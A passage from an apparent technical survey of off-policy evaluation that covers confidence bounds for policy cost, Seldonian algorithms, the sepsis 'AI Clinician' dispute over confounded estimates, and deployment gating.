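Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, made the bound much tighter by truncating the weighted rewards, replacing any above a threshold c with c. Truncation can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the truncated average is also a lower bound on the true one. The formula then uses c instead of the enormous b. Lowering the threshold narrows the margin but discards more reward, so they choose c on a twentieth of the episodes and calculate the bound on the rest.

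One experiment compared four methods on mountain car, a simulated task in which a weak engine has to get a car up a hill. The log contained 100,000 episodes of 20 decisions each. The largest possible weighted return was over a billion, but the largest in the log was about 316, and the average was 0.191.

| Method | 95% lower bound on the policy's value |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
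| Anderson's inequality, which uses the largest recorded value | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein with capping | 0.154 |

The second test used a simulator of online advertising, fitted to data from a large company's website. The new policy's true value was 0.086 clicks per episode, compared with 0.0765 for the old one. After 2 million episodes, the capped bound showed with 95% confidence that the new policy was better. A website with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day can collect that many episodes, but a hospital or a robotics laboratory can't.

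### Why a cost bound must be turned around

Capping the weights is safe for a lower bound on reward, but it makes a policy's cost look too low. In the earlier example of a vehicle that has an accident only if it takes no break in 20 decisions, the target policy has a true cost of 0.12 and each recorded accident has a weight of 3,325. A cap of 100 reduces each accident's weight to 100 and the expected estimate to 0.004. As the log grew, an upper bound calculated from the capped costs would approach 0.004, and the policy would wrongly appear to meet a limit of 0.10.

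The evaluator can avoid this by bounding M − C, where M is the largest possible total cost and C is the actual total. If L is a lower bound on the expected value of M − C, then M − L is an upper bound on the expected cost. Capping lowers L, which raises the upper bound, so it now errs toward overstating the cost.

In the example, M is 1, so an episode scores 1 if it has no accident and 0 if it has one. With a cap of 100, the upper bound approaches 0.34 with unlimited data and is typically about 0.59 with 10,000 episodes. Most of the excess comes from the uneven weights. A policy with the same action probabilities that never had an accident would still get an upper bound of about 0.58, so we could not use this log to show that such a policy meets a limit of 0.10.

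Using M − C as a reward, instead of estimating the cost C directly, also helps when actions are missing from the log. Thomas and colleagues prove that, for rewards that are never negative, importance sampling then underestimates the policy's value on average, so a lower bound on reward remains valid. Applied directly to costs, the same estimate counts every episode with an unrecorded action as having zero cost. Applied to M − C, it counts each of those episodes as having the maximum cost. If the warehouse robot would reverse near the loading bay in half of its episodes, an action missing from the log, and M is 100, the upper bound on cost approaches a value of at least 50 as the log grows. The policy then correctly fails the check under a limit of 25.

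Hanna and colleagues encountered the problem in preliminary experiments. Rewards in their two tasks were negative, so they behaved like costs, and importance sampling bounds were overconfident until the researchers rescaled returns to between 0 and 1. For costs, this is the same as using (M − C)/M.

Some deployment rules also need an upper bound on reward. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke, 2020) describes a method that replaces the current policy only when the lower bound on the new policy's reward is at least as high as the upper bound on the current policy's reward. The method can't cap the weighted rewards when computing the upper bound, so it uses their full range. This is practical in the paper's application, where the system makes one decision per search query, but the range would become enormous over 20 decisions. Checking a policy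 against a cost limit requires only one bound, because the limit is a known number.

### The t-test and the bootstrap

The evaluator can get a narrower margin by accepting assumptions that are only approximately true. Student's t-test assumes that the average of the weighted values has a normal distribution. The bootstrap creates thousands of artificial logs by drawing episodes from the real one with replacement. It repeats the estimate on each and, for a 95% upper bound, takes the value that 95% of the estimates don't exceed. Both methods are asymptotic, meaning their error rate approaches 5% as the log grows but can be higher for any finite log.

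In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) measured these error rates on artificial data with a long upper tail, similar to importance-weighted returns. They calculated 95% lower bounds from samples of 20 to 2,000 values, with 100,000 trials. The capped bound was never wrong in these trials. The t-test's error rate started well below 5% and rose toward 5% as the sample grew, while a refined bootstrap's error rate stayed near 5% throughout.

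These figures don't apply to upper bounds. With a long upper tail, the sample average is usually too low, which makes a lower bound cautious but an upper bound overconfident. In the vehicle example, 69% of logs with 10,000 episodes contain no accident. Every weighted cost in those logs is zero, so the t-test and the bootstrap both give an upper bound of zero. Their error rate is therefore at least 69% instead of the intended 5%. This is another reason to calculate a lower bound on M − C.

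Approximate bounds need much less data. On mountain car, a better policy passed the capped bound with 900 episodes, or 400 when the search stayed closer to the old policy. Across the paper's three tasks, improved policies could pass the bootstrap bound with as few as 50 episodes. On every task, a policy worse than the old one passed in fewer than 0.6% of trials. But the candidates came from a search for high reward, so probably few of them were bad enough to test the bound.

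### Bounds from learned models

Hanna and colleagues combined the bootstrap with learned models, fitting a new model to each resampled log and simulating the target policy in it. On mountain car and a task with cliffs, the bounds' error rates were generally close to 5% or lower, but could be higher when the log had only two episodes.

The bootstrap measures how much the estimate varies between logs, so it can't detect an error that every log produces. In the earlier two-decision vehicle example, the function class couldn't distinguish crowded from clear traffic, which put the estimated cost at 0.37, below the limit of 0.40, when the true cost was 0.43. As the log grows, the bootstrap's upper bound approaches 0.37, and the probability of wrongly accepting the policy rises towards 100%.

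Hanna and colleagues tested an inaccurate model on the cliff task, where it happened to make the bound too cautious. They warn that an error that made the bound too optimistic would make the method unsafe. They also derived a limit on the model's bias, but it grows with the largest possible return and is too loose to add to the margin.

A weighted doubly robust estimate avoids lasting bias from the model, but when there is little logged data it is biased towards the behaviour policy's value, as is weighted importance sampling. Hanna and colleagues consider this bias harmless when the test is only whether the new policy is better than the behaviour policy. When the test is a fixed cost limit, however, the bias can understate the cost of a policy riskier than the behaviour policy and let it pass.

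In *Safe Evaluation For Offline Learning* (2022), Radi, Hanna and colleagues used bootstrap bounds to decide when a policy in training was ready to run. In each of up to ten rounds on mountain car, they collected 300 episodes from the old controller, trained on 20 and tested on the rest. With model-based and doubly robust estimates, one learner's policy passed in the fourth round. With weighted importance sampling, no policy passed, although two of the three learners had outperformed the old controller.

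### Bounds from sets of value functions

*Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (Feng, Ren and colleagues, 2020) computes a bound without importance weights. The method considers every Q-function in a chosen class that fits the log well enough. For costs, the upper bound is the highest cost that any of these functions predicts for the target policy.

To measure fit, the method compares each prediction with the recorded cost plus the prediction for the next step. It multiplies these differences for pairs of recorded steps, gives more weight to pairs whose steps are similar, and averages the products. With unlimited data, the average is zero only for the true Q. In a finite log, chance can make the true Q's average nonzero, so the method allows for the largest average that chance could plausibly produce. The bound is valid at any sample size if the class contains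 the true Q. The evaluator doesn't need the behaviour policy's probabilities.

Feng and colleagues report tight intervals on several control tasks, but their general formula can be very loose. With γ = 0.99, costs of at most 1 per step and similarity weights of at most 1, it accepts any function whose average is below about 150 after a million steps. A function that predicts the same discounted cost, anywhere from 0 to 100, for every state and action has an average of at most 1, so the formula accepts it. If the class contains such functions, the upper bound is 100, the largest possible discounted cost.

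*CoinDICE* (2020) builds confidence intervals from the DICE approach. It reweights recorded steps to make the estimated cost as high as possible, much as COptiDICE does during training. It allows less reweighting as the log grows, so that the error rate approaches the chosen level.

### Algorithms that can return no solution

In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues build the test into the learning algorithm:

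1. Put a fifth of the episodes in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the training set to find one candidate with a high estimated reward that seems likely to pass the test.
3. Calculate the candidate's confidence bound on the test set.
4. Return the candidate if the bound meets the requirement, and otherwise return "no solution found".

Later work calls algorithms with this design Seldonian. For a cost limit, step 4 would require the upper bound to be at most d. The guarantee depends only on the final test, so a bad model or an overoptimistic search in step 2 leads to more rejections rather than more unsafe policies. But the algorithm may never return a policy. In the vehicle example, with 10,000 episodes and a limit of 0.10, it would typically return none even if the candidate never had accidents.

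The guarantee also covers only one run. A developer who gets no solution may collect a new log and try again, and each attempt is another chance to accept an unsafe policy. The 2015 paper gave the maximum probability of any such error over k attempts as 2δ. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected this to kδ, which is 50% for ten attempts with δ = 5%. The ten rounds of Radi and colleagues have the same problem, even though each used new test episodes. Testing each of ten attempts at 0.5% would keep the total at 5% or below and widen Hoeffding's margin by only a third.

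Jiang and Li tested how strict an acceptance rule should be. On mountain car, they scored each of 40 candidate policies as its estimated value minus C standard errors. They chose the candidate with the highest score, or kept the old policy if no score exceeded the old policy's value. When the candidates were mostly good, C = 0 gave the best results because a margin only delayed improvement. When Jiang and Li deliberately trained bad candidates, smaller values of C made the rule less safe.

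Success without a margin on good candidates doesn't justify dropping the margin, because an evaluator doesn't know in advance whether the candidates are good. Doubly robust estimates let the rule accept good policies that it rejected with importance sampling. At 5,000 episodes, the rule was also at least as safe with doubly robust estimates as with importance sampling for the same C. The scores aren't valid confidence bounds for the chosen policy, though, because selecting the highest of 40 scores favours overestimates.

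### A bound inside the training loop

*Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues, 2025) uses the capped bound during training. Its method, Safe OPG, is for recommender systems that make one decision per user and sometimes have new items to offer. Safe OPG requires the lower bound on reward to exceed a threshold, set at 95% of the old policy's average reward. Whenever the bound is too low, training puts more weight on imitating recorded actions that earned a reward.

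One test of Safe OPG used a document-labelling dataset with 8,000 actions available to the old policy and 2,000 new ones. Two standard methods fell below the threshold in all 30 runs for each of three behaviour policies, while Safe OPG never did. But Safe OPG chose new actions only 1% to 9% of the time, compared with 12% to 30% for the standard methods.

Thirty runs without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of up to 9.5%. The exact guarantee also doesn't apply, because training repeatedly tests the policy on the same held-out records and changes it in response.

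Kiyohara and colleagues also tried deploying policies in stages, with later policies allowed to use up any margin left by earlier ones. This increased the use of new actions, but with five stages and a nearly optimal behaviour policy, 2 of 30 runs fell below the threshold. The rule constrains only the average over deployments, so under a cost limit of 25, a first policy with a cost of 10 would allow a second with a cost of 40.

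### Bounds on the next episode

Conformal prediction bounds the outcome of the next episode rather than the average outcome. Suppose we have recorded 999 episodes while running the target policy itself. If we rank these and the next episode by cost, the next episode is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places. Its cost therefore has at least a 95% probability of being no higher than the 950th lowest recorded cost, whatever the distribution of costs.

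When the data come from another policy, the method weights the recorded episodes to match the target policy. It also gives the new episode a weight and assumes that episode has the maximum possible cost. If its weight is more than 5% of the total, the 95% upper bound equals that maximum. According to *PERRY* (Mandyam, Meng and colleagues, 2025), Taufiq and colleagues were the first to use this method for off-policy evaluation of single decisions, in 2022. Foffano and colleagues extended it to several decisions in 2023, but their version requires an integral that is hard to compute when states are continuous.

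A high-probability bound on the next episode's cost doesn't bound the policy's average cost. If a policy has a cost of 1,000 in 4% of episodes and zero in the rest, zero is a valid 95% upper bound on the next episode's cost, but the average is 40.

Mandyam and colleagues present two methods that add simulated episodes to the log. One of them, CP-Gen, pairs each recorded episode with simulated ones from the same starting state and finds a 95% range for the differences between their returns. It then adds this range to the target policy's average simulated return. Because exact matches are rare in large problems, CP-Gen averages importance weights over similar starting states and similar return differences.

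The guarantee has to account for the error this averaging introduces. If a state has four measurements and "similar" means within 0.1, the formula requires about 10^17 episodes, ignoring constants, to bring its sampling term below 0.1.

CP-Gen's theorem covers the difference between one real and one simulated episode, but Mandyam and colleagues use the result as an interval for the average return. Rare accidents can make that interval wrong. Suppose the simulator never produces an accident, but one real episode in 100 has an accident with a cost of 1,000, and all other costs are zero. The 95% range of differences contains only zero, so the interval puts the average cost at zero when it is actually 10.

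The other method, DR-PPI, estimates the average directly. It trains a simulator on half of the log and uses weighted episodes from the other half to correct the simulated average. It then swaps the halves and combines the results. Its confidence interval relies on a normal approximation, so the guarantee is asymptotic.

The researchers also cap the weights at √n, which their theory doesn't cover. With 10,000 episodes, the cap is 100, the same value that reduced the estimate of the vehicle's expected cost from 0.12 to 0.004. Mandyam and colleagues report that their intervals consistently contained the true values in simulated inventory, robot and healthcare tasks.

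### Bounds on the distribution of cost

An evaluator who wants to limit bad episodes can also bound the distribution of cost. The evaluator chooses a threshold and scores each episode 1 if its cost stays within the threshold and 0 otherwise. A lower bound on the weighted average of these scores limits how often the target policy would exceed the threshold. The evaluator can repeat this for several thresholds, dividing the permitted 5% error among them so that all the bounds hold together.

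Suppose the bounds show that at most 10% of episodes cost more than 10 and at most 1% cost more than 100, and that no episode can cost more than 1,000. The average cost is then at most

0.90 × 10 + 0.09 × 100 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 28

The worst tenth of episodes averages at most (9 + 10)/0.10 = 190.

For rare events, the number of episodes needed depends heavily on the choice of inequality. Suppose a log of the target policy contains no episode above a threshold, and the evaluator wants to show with 95% confidence that at most 0.5% of episodes exceed it. Hoeffding's inequality requires about 60,000 episodes and the empirical Bernstein inequality about 1,700. An exact binomial calculation requires only about 600, but it doesn't work for weighted episodes.

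### What each guarantee assumes

In the table, "exact" means the stated error rate holds at any sample size if the assumptions are true. For costs, importance-sampling methods should bound M − C from below.

| Method | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding or empirical Bernstein | exact | independent episodes, known behaviour probabilities, known largest weight and cost |
| Capped bound (Thomas and colleagues) | exact | independent episodes, known behaviour probabilities, known largest cost |
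| t-test | asymptotic | known behaviour probabilities, enough episodes for a nearly normal average |
| Bootstrap with importance sampling | asymptotic | known behaviour probabilities, a log that represents rare costly episodes |
| Bootstrap with a learned model | asymptotic | a model class that contains the true environment, good coverage |
| Kernel Bellman statistics (Feng and colleagues) | exact | a function class that contains the true Q |
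| CoinDICE | asymptotic | suitable function classes, good coverage |
| Weighted conformal prediction | exact, for the next episode only | correct weights |
| CP-Gen (Mandyam and colleagues) | exact apart from an added error term, for pairs of episodes | known behaviour probabilities, policies and an environment that change smoothly between similar states |
| DR-PPI (Mandyam and colleagues) | asymptotic | known behaviour probabilities, good coverage, limited weights |
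| Safe OPG (Kiyohara and colleagues) | exact only for a policy independent of the test records | one decision per user, known behaviour probabilities |
| Every method above | as stated | an environment that does not change after deployment |

In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues warn that their guarantees are only approximate if the environment changes, and suggest that this may matter more than the t-test's false assumption of normality. Suppose a log of summer trips gives a vehicle policy's accident rate an upper bound of 0.18, under a limit of 0.20, and the true summer rate is 0.16. If winter roads raise the rate by half, it becomes 0.24. Logging more summer trips would only move the bound closer to 0.16. Deployment can also change the environment, for example if other drivers behave differently around automated vehicles.

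An engineer who can bound the size of the change can add a margin for it. If at most one step in 1,000 would turn out differently, at most 2% of 20-step episodes would be affected, so the expected cost could rise by at most 2% of the maximum. The one-in-1,000 figure would have to come from knowledge outside the log. For 1,000-step episodes, the same calculation gives a margin of 63% of the maximum. If each step can cost up to 1, that margin is 630, far more than a cost limit of 25.

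## What happened when estimates were used to judge medical treatment policies?

The best-known medical use of off-policy evaluation concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. One off-policy estimate suggested that a treatment policy would greatly reduce deaths. Other analyses of similar data showed that such estimates can depend on a few dozen unusual patients and can make giving no treatment look best.

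### The AI Clinician

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, trained a policy to choose doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors. They trained it on 80% of 17,083 intensive care admissions in MIMIC-III, a database from a Boston teaching hospital, and kept the rest for choosing a model. The final test used 79,073 admissions from 128 other hospitals. They set up the problem as follows:

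- **State:** 48 measurements, such as vital signs and laboratory results, for each four-hour period. A clustering algorithm sorted these records into 750 groups of similar patients, and each group became a state.
- **Action:** one of five dose levels for fluids combined with one of five for vasopressors, giving 25 actions.
- **Reward:** +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step.

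Komorowski and colleagues limited their policy to treatments that doctors had given reasonably often in the same state. They built 500 versions from different clusterings, estimated each version's value with weighted importance sampling, and used the bootstrap to calculate confidence bounds. They selected the version with the highest lower bound. On the test hospitals, its median estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. They concluded that its treatments were "on average reliably higher" in value.

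The size of this gain is a reason for caution. The average episode in the Boston data lasted about 14 steps. Survival after 14 steps is worth 100 × 0.99^13, or about 88, so a value of 84.5 would imply a death rate of about 2%. The same calculation gives 18% for the doctors' treatment decisions, close to the 16.4% of patients who died in the test hospitals. These figures would differ for episodes of other lengths, but the estimate implies that better doses of two common treatments would prevent most deaths.

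The result also depended on how the analysis represented the doctors' behaviour. Komorowski and colleagues kept the AI policy fixed and re-estimated the doctors' policy with 500 different clusterings. The lower bound for the AI policy exceeded the upper bound for the doctors in 66.4% of them. Their selection procedure discarded versions whose clustering produced a low estimate, so it favoured clusterings that gave high estimates by chance as well as good policies. Testing on separate hospitals reduces this selection effect in the final estimate, but does not correct errors that both databases share.

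### Twenty-five patients out of 3,855

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) examined this kind of estimate a few months before the AI Clinician paper appeared. The two papers share three authors. The researchers trained their own policy using data on sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, with four-hour steps, 750 clusters and 25 actions.

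The policy recommended a single action in each state, so an episode had a non-zero weight only if the doctors had followed the recommendation at every step. On average, only 25 of the 3,855 test patients met this condition. Even with equal weights, 25 patients are too few to estimate mortality precisely. If five of them died, the 95% confidence interval for the death rate would run from about 7% to 41%.

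Those 25 patients also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 steps compared with 13 for all patients, because a shorter stay gives the policy fewer chances to differ from the doctors' decisions. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients, so choosing a policy that resembles normal practice would not remove the problem.

To avoid zero weights, Komorowski and colleagues assumed that their policy took the recommended action 99% of the time and some other action 1% of the time. If the 1% is divided evenly among the other 24 actions, each disagreement between clinician and policy still reduces an episode's weight by a factor of about 2,400 relative to agreement on an equally common action. Every patient then has some weight, but those whose treatment matched the policy throughout can still dominate the estimate.

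Gottesman and colleagues also compared estimators on the same data. The doctors' policy had a value of about 30. A learned model gave the new policy a value of about 70, although zero deaths and average-length stays would give only about 50. Basic importance sampling gave values far outside the possible range of −100 to 100. Weighted doubly robust estimation favoured the new policy, but it used the same optimistic model. With weighted per-decision importance sampling, the new policy's apparent advantage disappeared, and a policy of never giving either treatment looked best.

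That last result occurs because the patients whose care matches a no-treatment policy are those whose doctors never thought they needed fluids or vasopressors. These patients usually survive, and the estimator attributes their survival to the policy.

Small changes in how states were defined also changed the policy. With 100 clusters, rerunning the clustering from different random starting points produced policies that agreed with the original on only about 26% of treatment choices. With 200 clusters, agreement fell to 14%.

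### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) re-examined the method in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, using 5,366 MIMIC-III patients who had all received both fluids and vasopressors. In most of their repetitions, a policy that gave no drugs had a higher estimated value than the doctors' policy. They argued that this estimate was biased towards healthier patients and that the AI Clinician's estimate could have the same bias.

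Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) agreed in a published reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, that the no-drug estimate was misleading. But they said the AI Clinician could not have the same problem, because a policy shaped by this bias would mostly recommend no treatment, while theirs recommended vasopressors more often than doctors gave them. They also objected that Jeter and colleagues had used a different model and a much smaller group of patients, and had left out those for whom the hard decision is whether to start treatment.

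The objections about the model and the patients are fair, since the re-examination was not a replication. The argument about bias is weaker, because it shows only that the AI Clinician is not a no-treatment policy. The patients whose treatment matched its recommendations could still have been healthier than average. Ruling this out would require comparing how ill the heavily weighted patients were with how ill the others were.

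To defend the transition model, the reply reported a simulation of 2.5 million patients treated according to the doctors' policy. The simulation predicted mortality of 22.47%, and actual mortality was 22.5%. The match shows that the model can reproduce mortality under the doctors' policy, but it doesn't test the model's predictions for a policy that acts differently.

The reply also reported that, in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had taken the recommended action more than 5% of the time. This is evidence of coverage for single steps, but not for whole episodes. Even if doctors independently agreed with the policy half the time at each step, only about one 14-step episode in 16,000 would match it throughout, or about five of the 79,073 test admissions.

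The original paper also presented as evidence a graph showing that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses were close to the recommended ones. Gottesman and colleagues had found the same U-shaped pattern for a random policy and for a policy of never treating. Sicker patients receive higher doses and die more often, so the pattern can appear even when the recommendations are useless. The reply acknowledged that the original graph was also flawed because it averaged dose differences over each patient's stay, so a patient who received a litre more than recommended and later a litre less counted as a perfect match.

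Wighton (2018) announced the system on Imperial College London's website when it was first published, in *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*. In their later reply, Komorowski and colleagues described it as a proof of concept that was "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses to patients. Both sides agreed that it needed more testing before use.

### Different policies with similar estimates

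In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) tested how much a learned sepsis policy depends on choices that researchers often make without much discussion. They used a neural network instead of the AI Clinician's table of states and trained it on records of 7,956 MIMIC-III patients.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the learned policy |
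|---|---|
| Leave past treatment out of the state | some vasopressor recommended at every step, with much higher doses of both treatments |
| Use four-hour steps instead of one-hour steps | 40% more frequent use of vasopressors |
| Use another standard network to summarise the patient's history | more frequent use of fluids |
| Change only the random seed | noticeably different use of vasopressors |

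Policies trained with different random seeds recommended different treatments but had similar values under weighted doubly robust estimation, so the estimates gave no reason to prefer one over another. If the policies differ in safety, a developer who chooses the one with the highest estimate is choosing mostly by chance.

Lu and colleagues also found that their policies recommended vasopressors for patients with mild organ failure five to seven times as often as doctors gave them, and rarely recommended the high doses that doctors commonly gave the sickest patients. They considered these recommendations clearly harmful and suspected that the network was extrapolating to treatments that were rare in the data.

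Shorter time steps follow the doctors' decisions more closely, but they lengthen the horizon and make importance weights more uneven. Three days contain 18 four-hour decisions or 72 hourly ones. The best step length was still an open question in 2025, when *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* examined it.

### When sicker patients get more treatment

Doctors also act on signs that the records don't contain, such as a patient's colour or how hard they are struggling to breathe. If such a sign affects both the treatment and the outcome, it is a confounder, and treatments given to sicker patients look more dangerous than they are.

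Suppose 1,000 patients look fairly well and 1,000 look very ill, but the records don't show which is which. Doctors give a drug to 10% of the first group and 90% of the second. The drug helps both groups.

| | Treated | Deaths | Untreated | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look fairly well | 100 | 5 (5%) | 900 | 90 (10%) |
| Look very ill | 900 | 360 (40%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| All patients, as recorded | 1,000 | 365 (36.5%) | 1,000 | 140 (14%) |

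An evaluator using the records would estimate a death rate of 36.5% if everyone were treated and 14% if nobody were. The true rates are 22.5% and 30%. If the limit were a 25% death rate, the evaluator would reject treating everyone, which is safe, and accept treating nobody, which is unsafe. Importance sampling, the direct method and doubly robust estimation would all give the same wrong answer, and more records would make the evaluator more confident in it.

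The AI Clinician favored giving less fluid. Palmer and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Critical Care* that it was hard to tell whether giving less fluid improves survival or whether patients who need less fluid are more likely to survive.

Confounding can also arise from information that is in the records but not in the state. Lu and colleagues suggest this is why their policy overtreated patients when they left past treatment out of the state. Doctors withhold fluid from patients who have already had a lot, because more would be dangerous. If the state omits the earlier fluid, these patients look like any others, and withholding treatment seems to cause their worse outcomes. An analyst can fix this by adding the missing variable. But Gottesman and colleagues point out that no statistical test can confirm that the data contain every confounder.

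### Turning one estimate into a range

Lu and colleagues call their work a sensitivity analysis because they varied the modelling choices. In studies of confounding, the term refers to a different method, in which the evaluator assumes a limit on how strongly an unrecorded factor could affect the data, then calculates every result consistent with that limit.

In the example, the unknown quantity for a policy of treating nobody is how many of the 1,000 treated patients would have died without the drug. The recorded death rate among untreated patients is 14%. Suppose the treated patients' death rate without the drug could be up to k times higher or lower than this. The policy's overall death rate is then at most

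0.5 × 14% + 0.5 × k × 14%

and dividing by k instead of multiplying gives the lowest possible rate.

| Assumption about hidden differences | Possible death rate if nobody is treated |
|---|---|
| None (k = 1) | 14% |
| Up to a factor of 2 | 10.5% to 21% |
| Up to a factor of 3 | 9.3% to 28% |
| No limit | 7% to 57% |

The whole range stays below the 25% limit as long as k is less than about 2.6. The evaluator can't determine k from the records alone, but can ask doctors whether the treated patients could have been more than 2.6 times as likely to die without the drug. In the example, the true factor is 3.3, so a doctor who knew how ill these patients looked would have good reason to reject the estimate.

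The range of possible values for an estimate widens quickly when a policy makes many decisions. If a hidden variable could make the doctors' true action probabilities differ from the estimated ones by a factor of 1.2 at each step, an importance weight over 14 steps could be wrong by a factor of 1.2^14, or about 13.

Another approach uses recorded measurements as indirect evidence about the hidden state. *Proximal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tests this in a sepsis simulator with 2,880 states but only 1,440 possible observations, so the log can't fully identify the patient's condition. Such methods still depend on the assumption that the measurements carry enough information about the hidden state.

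### Which estimators select good policies?

Researchers can check the estimators with simulated patients. Tang and Wiens compared four estimators on the 96 policies from their sepsis simulator, using 10,000 validation episodes with randomly chosen treatments.

| Estimator | Rank correlation with true values |
|---|---|
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.89 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.74 |
| Learned model | 0.66 |
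| Weighted doubly robust | 0.64 |

The doubly robust estimator ranked policies less accurately than either of the two methods it combined, and sometimes selected a policy far worse than the best one. Importance sampling separated good policies from bad ones fairly well, but its scores for good policies covered almost the whole range from −1 to 1. Values taken directly from training were much worse at ranking policies, with rank correlations below 0.3.

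Fitted Q-evaluation is slow because it requires a new series of regressions for every policy. Tang and Wiens therefore used importance sampling to narrow 96 candidate policies to 24, then ranked those with fitted Q-evaluation. This two-stage method selected policies at least as good as those chosen by fitted Q-evaluation alone, with much less computation. However, the importance sampling stage became less reliable when there were only 500 validation episodes.

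These tests were easier than a hospital evaluation. Random treatment rules out confounding and covers every action, and the simulator has no missing measurements. When Tang and Wiens used data from a nearly optimal policy with little exploration, the selected policies were slightly worse.

### Medical papers since 2025

Some recent papers report several estimators instead of relying on one. In *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine*, Weng, Lee and colleagues (2026) used MIMIC-III data to train policies for setting mechanical ventilators. They added doctors' and nurses' notes to the state after separating new information from text copied from earlier notes. They evaluated the policies with a learned model, fitted Q-evaluation, weighted importance sampling and weighted doubly robust estimation. Policies using the new state scored better on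 all four than policies using no notes or unprocessed notes.

Notes may reduce confounding because they can record signs that influenced the doctors but don't appear among the measurements. Agreement between the four estimators is also better evidence than a single estimate. But they all use the same patients, so an unrecorded confounder could bias all four in the same direction. Their agreement on which policy is better also doesn't show how safe that policy is. The reward measures changes in blood oxygen and penalises aggressive ventilator settings, so even an exact estimate of it would not give a death rate.

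Abdelwahed, Hanna and Taylor (2024), in *Conservative Evaluation of Offline Policy Learning*, applied the same kind of bootstrap test that Radi and colleagues used to real medical data. With historical patient records, they couldn't run an approved policy to check whether approving it was right, as they could in a simulator.

Like the AI Clinician, the later policies in *Smart Imitator* (2025) recommend more vasopressors than doctors gave. This agreement is weak evidence by itself, because doctors' habits can create the same confounding in many datasets. *Smart Imitator* also cites clinical trials in support. Randomised trials are more informative because they assign treatment by chance rather than by the patient's condition.

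Trial evidence on giving less fluid and earlier vasopressors is mixed. In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues cited a trial in which early vasopressors improved control of shock and a small trial whose results favoured restricting fluids. The larger CLOVERS trial, published in 2023, compared less fluid and earlier vasopressors with more fluid in 1,563 patients with sepsis and low blood pressure. Death rates by day 90 were nearly the same, at 14.0% and 14.9% respectively.

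CLOVERS gave each group one general strategy, while the AI Clinician adjusts doses to the individual patient, so the trial doesn't show that the AI Clinician would fail. But it doesn't support a fall in mortality as large as the off-policy estimate implied. Neither the AI Clinician paper nor Weng and colleagues' paper tested its policy on patients, so neither has patient outcomes under its policy to compare with its estimates.

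## What can be done before deployment when the estimate cannot settle the matter?

If the cost limit is 25, a confidence interval from 15 to 40 supports neither accepting nor rejecting the policy. The evaluator can keep the old policy, change the new one so that the logged data cover it better, or gather more evidence. Researchers disagree about how far to trust these intervals, so even a narrow one might not settle the matter.

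### A gate or a screen

Steier calls off-policy intervals "a natural deployment gate". Their main attraction is that an inconclusive result is visible as a wide interval, which tells the operator to wait, whereas a point estimate is a single number however poor the logged data are.

Some researchers, such as Kiyohara and colleagues, would use the estimates only to discard weak candidates before live tests. *Off-Policy Evaluation with Out-of-Sample Guarantees* (2023) cautions that conclusions from past decisions are only as credible as the assumptions behind them. An interval can therefore be narrow but wrong, for example if the log omits a confounder.

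But screening depends on the same assumptions. In the earlier example of a drug given mostly to sicker patients, a screen would have discarded the policy of treating everyone, which was safe, and kept the policy of treating nobody. Screening also relies on a live trial, and according to the 2023 paper, testing new policies in safety-critical settings is often unethical without severe restrictions.

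The case for using off-policy estimates as a gate for deployment is strongest when the logging was designed to satisfy their assumptions. If a program chose the logged actions at random and recorded the probabilities, the evaluator knows the weights and can rule out confounding. The evaluator can't do this when doctors or drivers chose the actions, so the estimates can then be used at most to screen policies.

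Netflix comes close to the ideal conditions for off-policy evaluation. *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (Kong, Abbasi and colleagues, 2026) reports that a small share of members see artwork chosen at random with known probabilities. Each choice stands alone rather than forming part of a sequence. The researchers used these data to estimate the gains from three new selection systems on five display formats, then tested each system live for at least four weeks.

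| System | Estimated gain across the five formats | Formats with a gain above 1% | Live result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image features added | −0.32% to 1.07% | 1 | no significant change |
| One model for all formats | −0.30% to 2.24% | 2 | no significant change |
| Both changes | −0.09% to 5.69% | 3 | +0.127% |

The estimates correctly identified the best of the three systems. Their size can't be checked against the live test, which used a different measure covering all formats together. But Kong and colleagues treat an estimated gain above 1% as materially large, and two systems with such gains made no measurable difference in the live test. The estimates were useful for screening, but a deployment rule that required one such gain would have passed all three systems.

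### Measuring coverage and declining to judge

An evaluator can test whether the log covers the target policy before looking at the cost estimate. Steier proposes these steps:

1. Simulate the target policy in a learned model, and train a classifier to distinguish the simulated states and actions from the recorded ones.
2. Convert the classifier's probabilities into weights, and cap the largest.
3. Decline to judge if the effective sample size is below 200 at any step of the episode, or if more than 1% of the weights exceed 30.

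Another test checks whether the fitted values depend too heavily on a few records. Steier presents the thresholds as practical defaults and lists a gate with known error rates as an open problem. A threshold of 200 is low for rare accidents, because even 200 accident-free episodes from the target policy itself would show only that the accident rate is below 1.5%, with 95% confidence.

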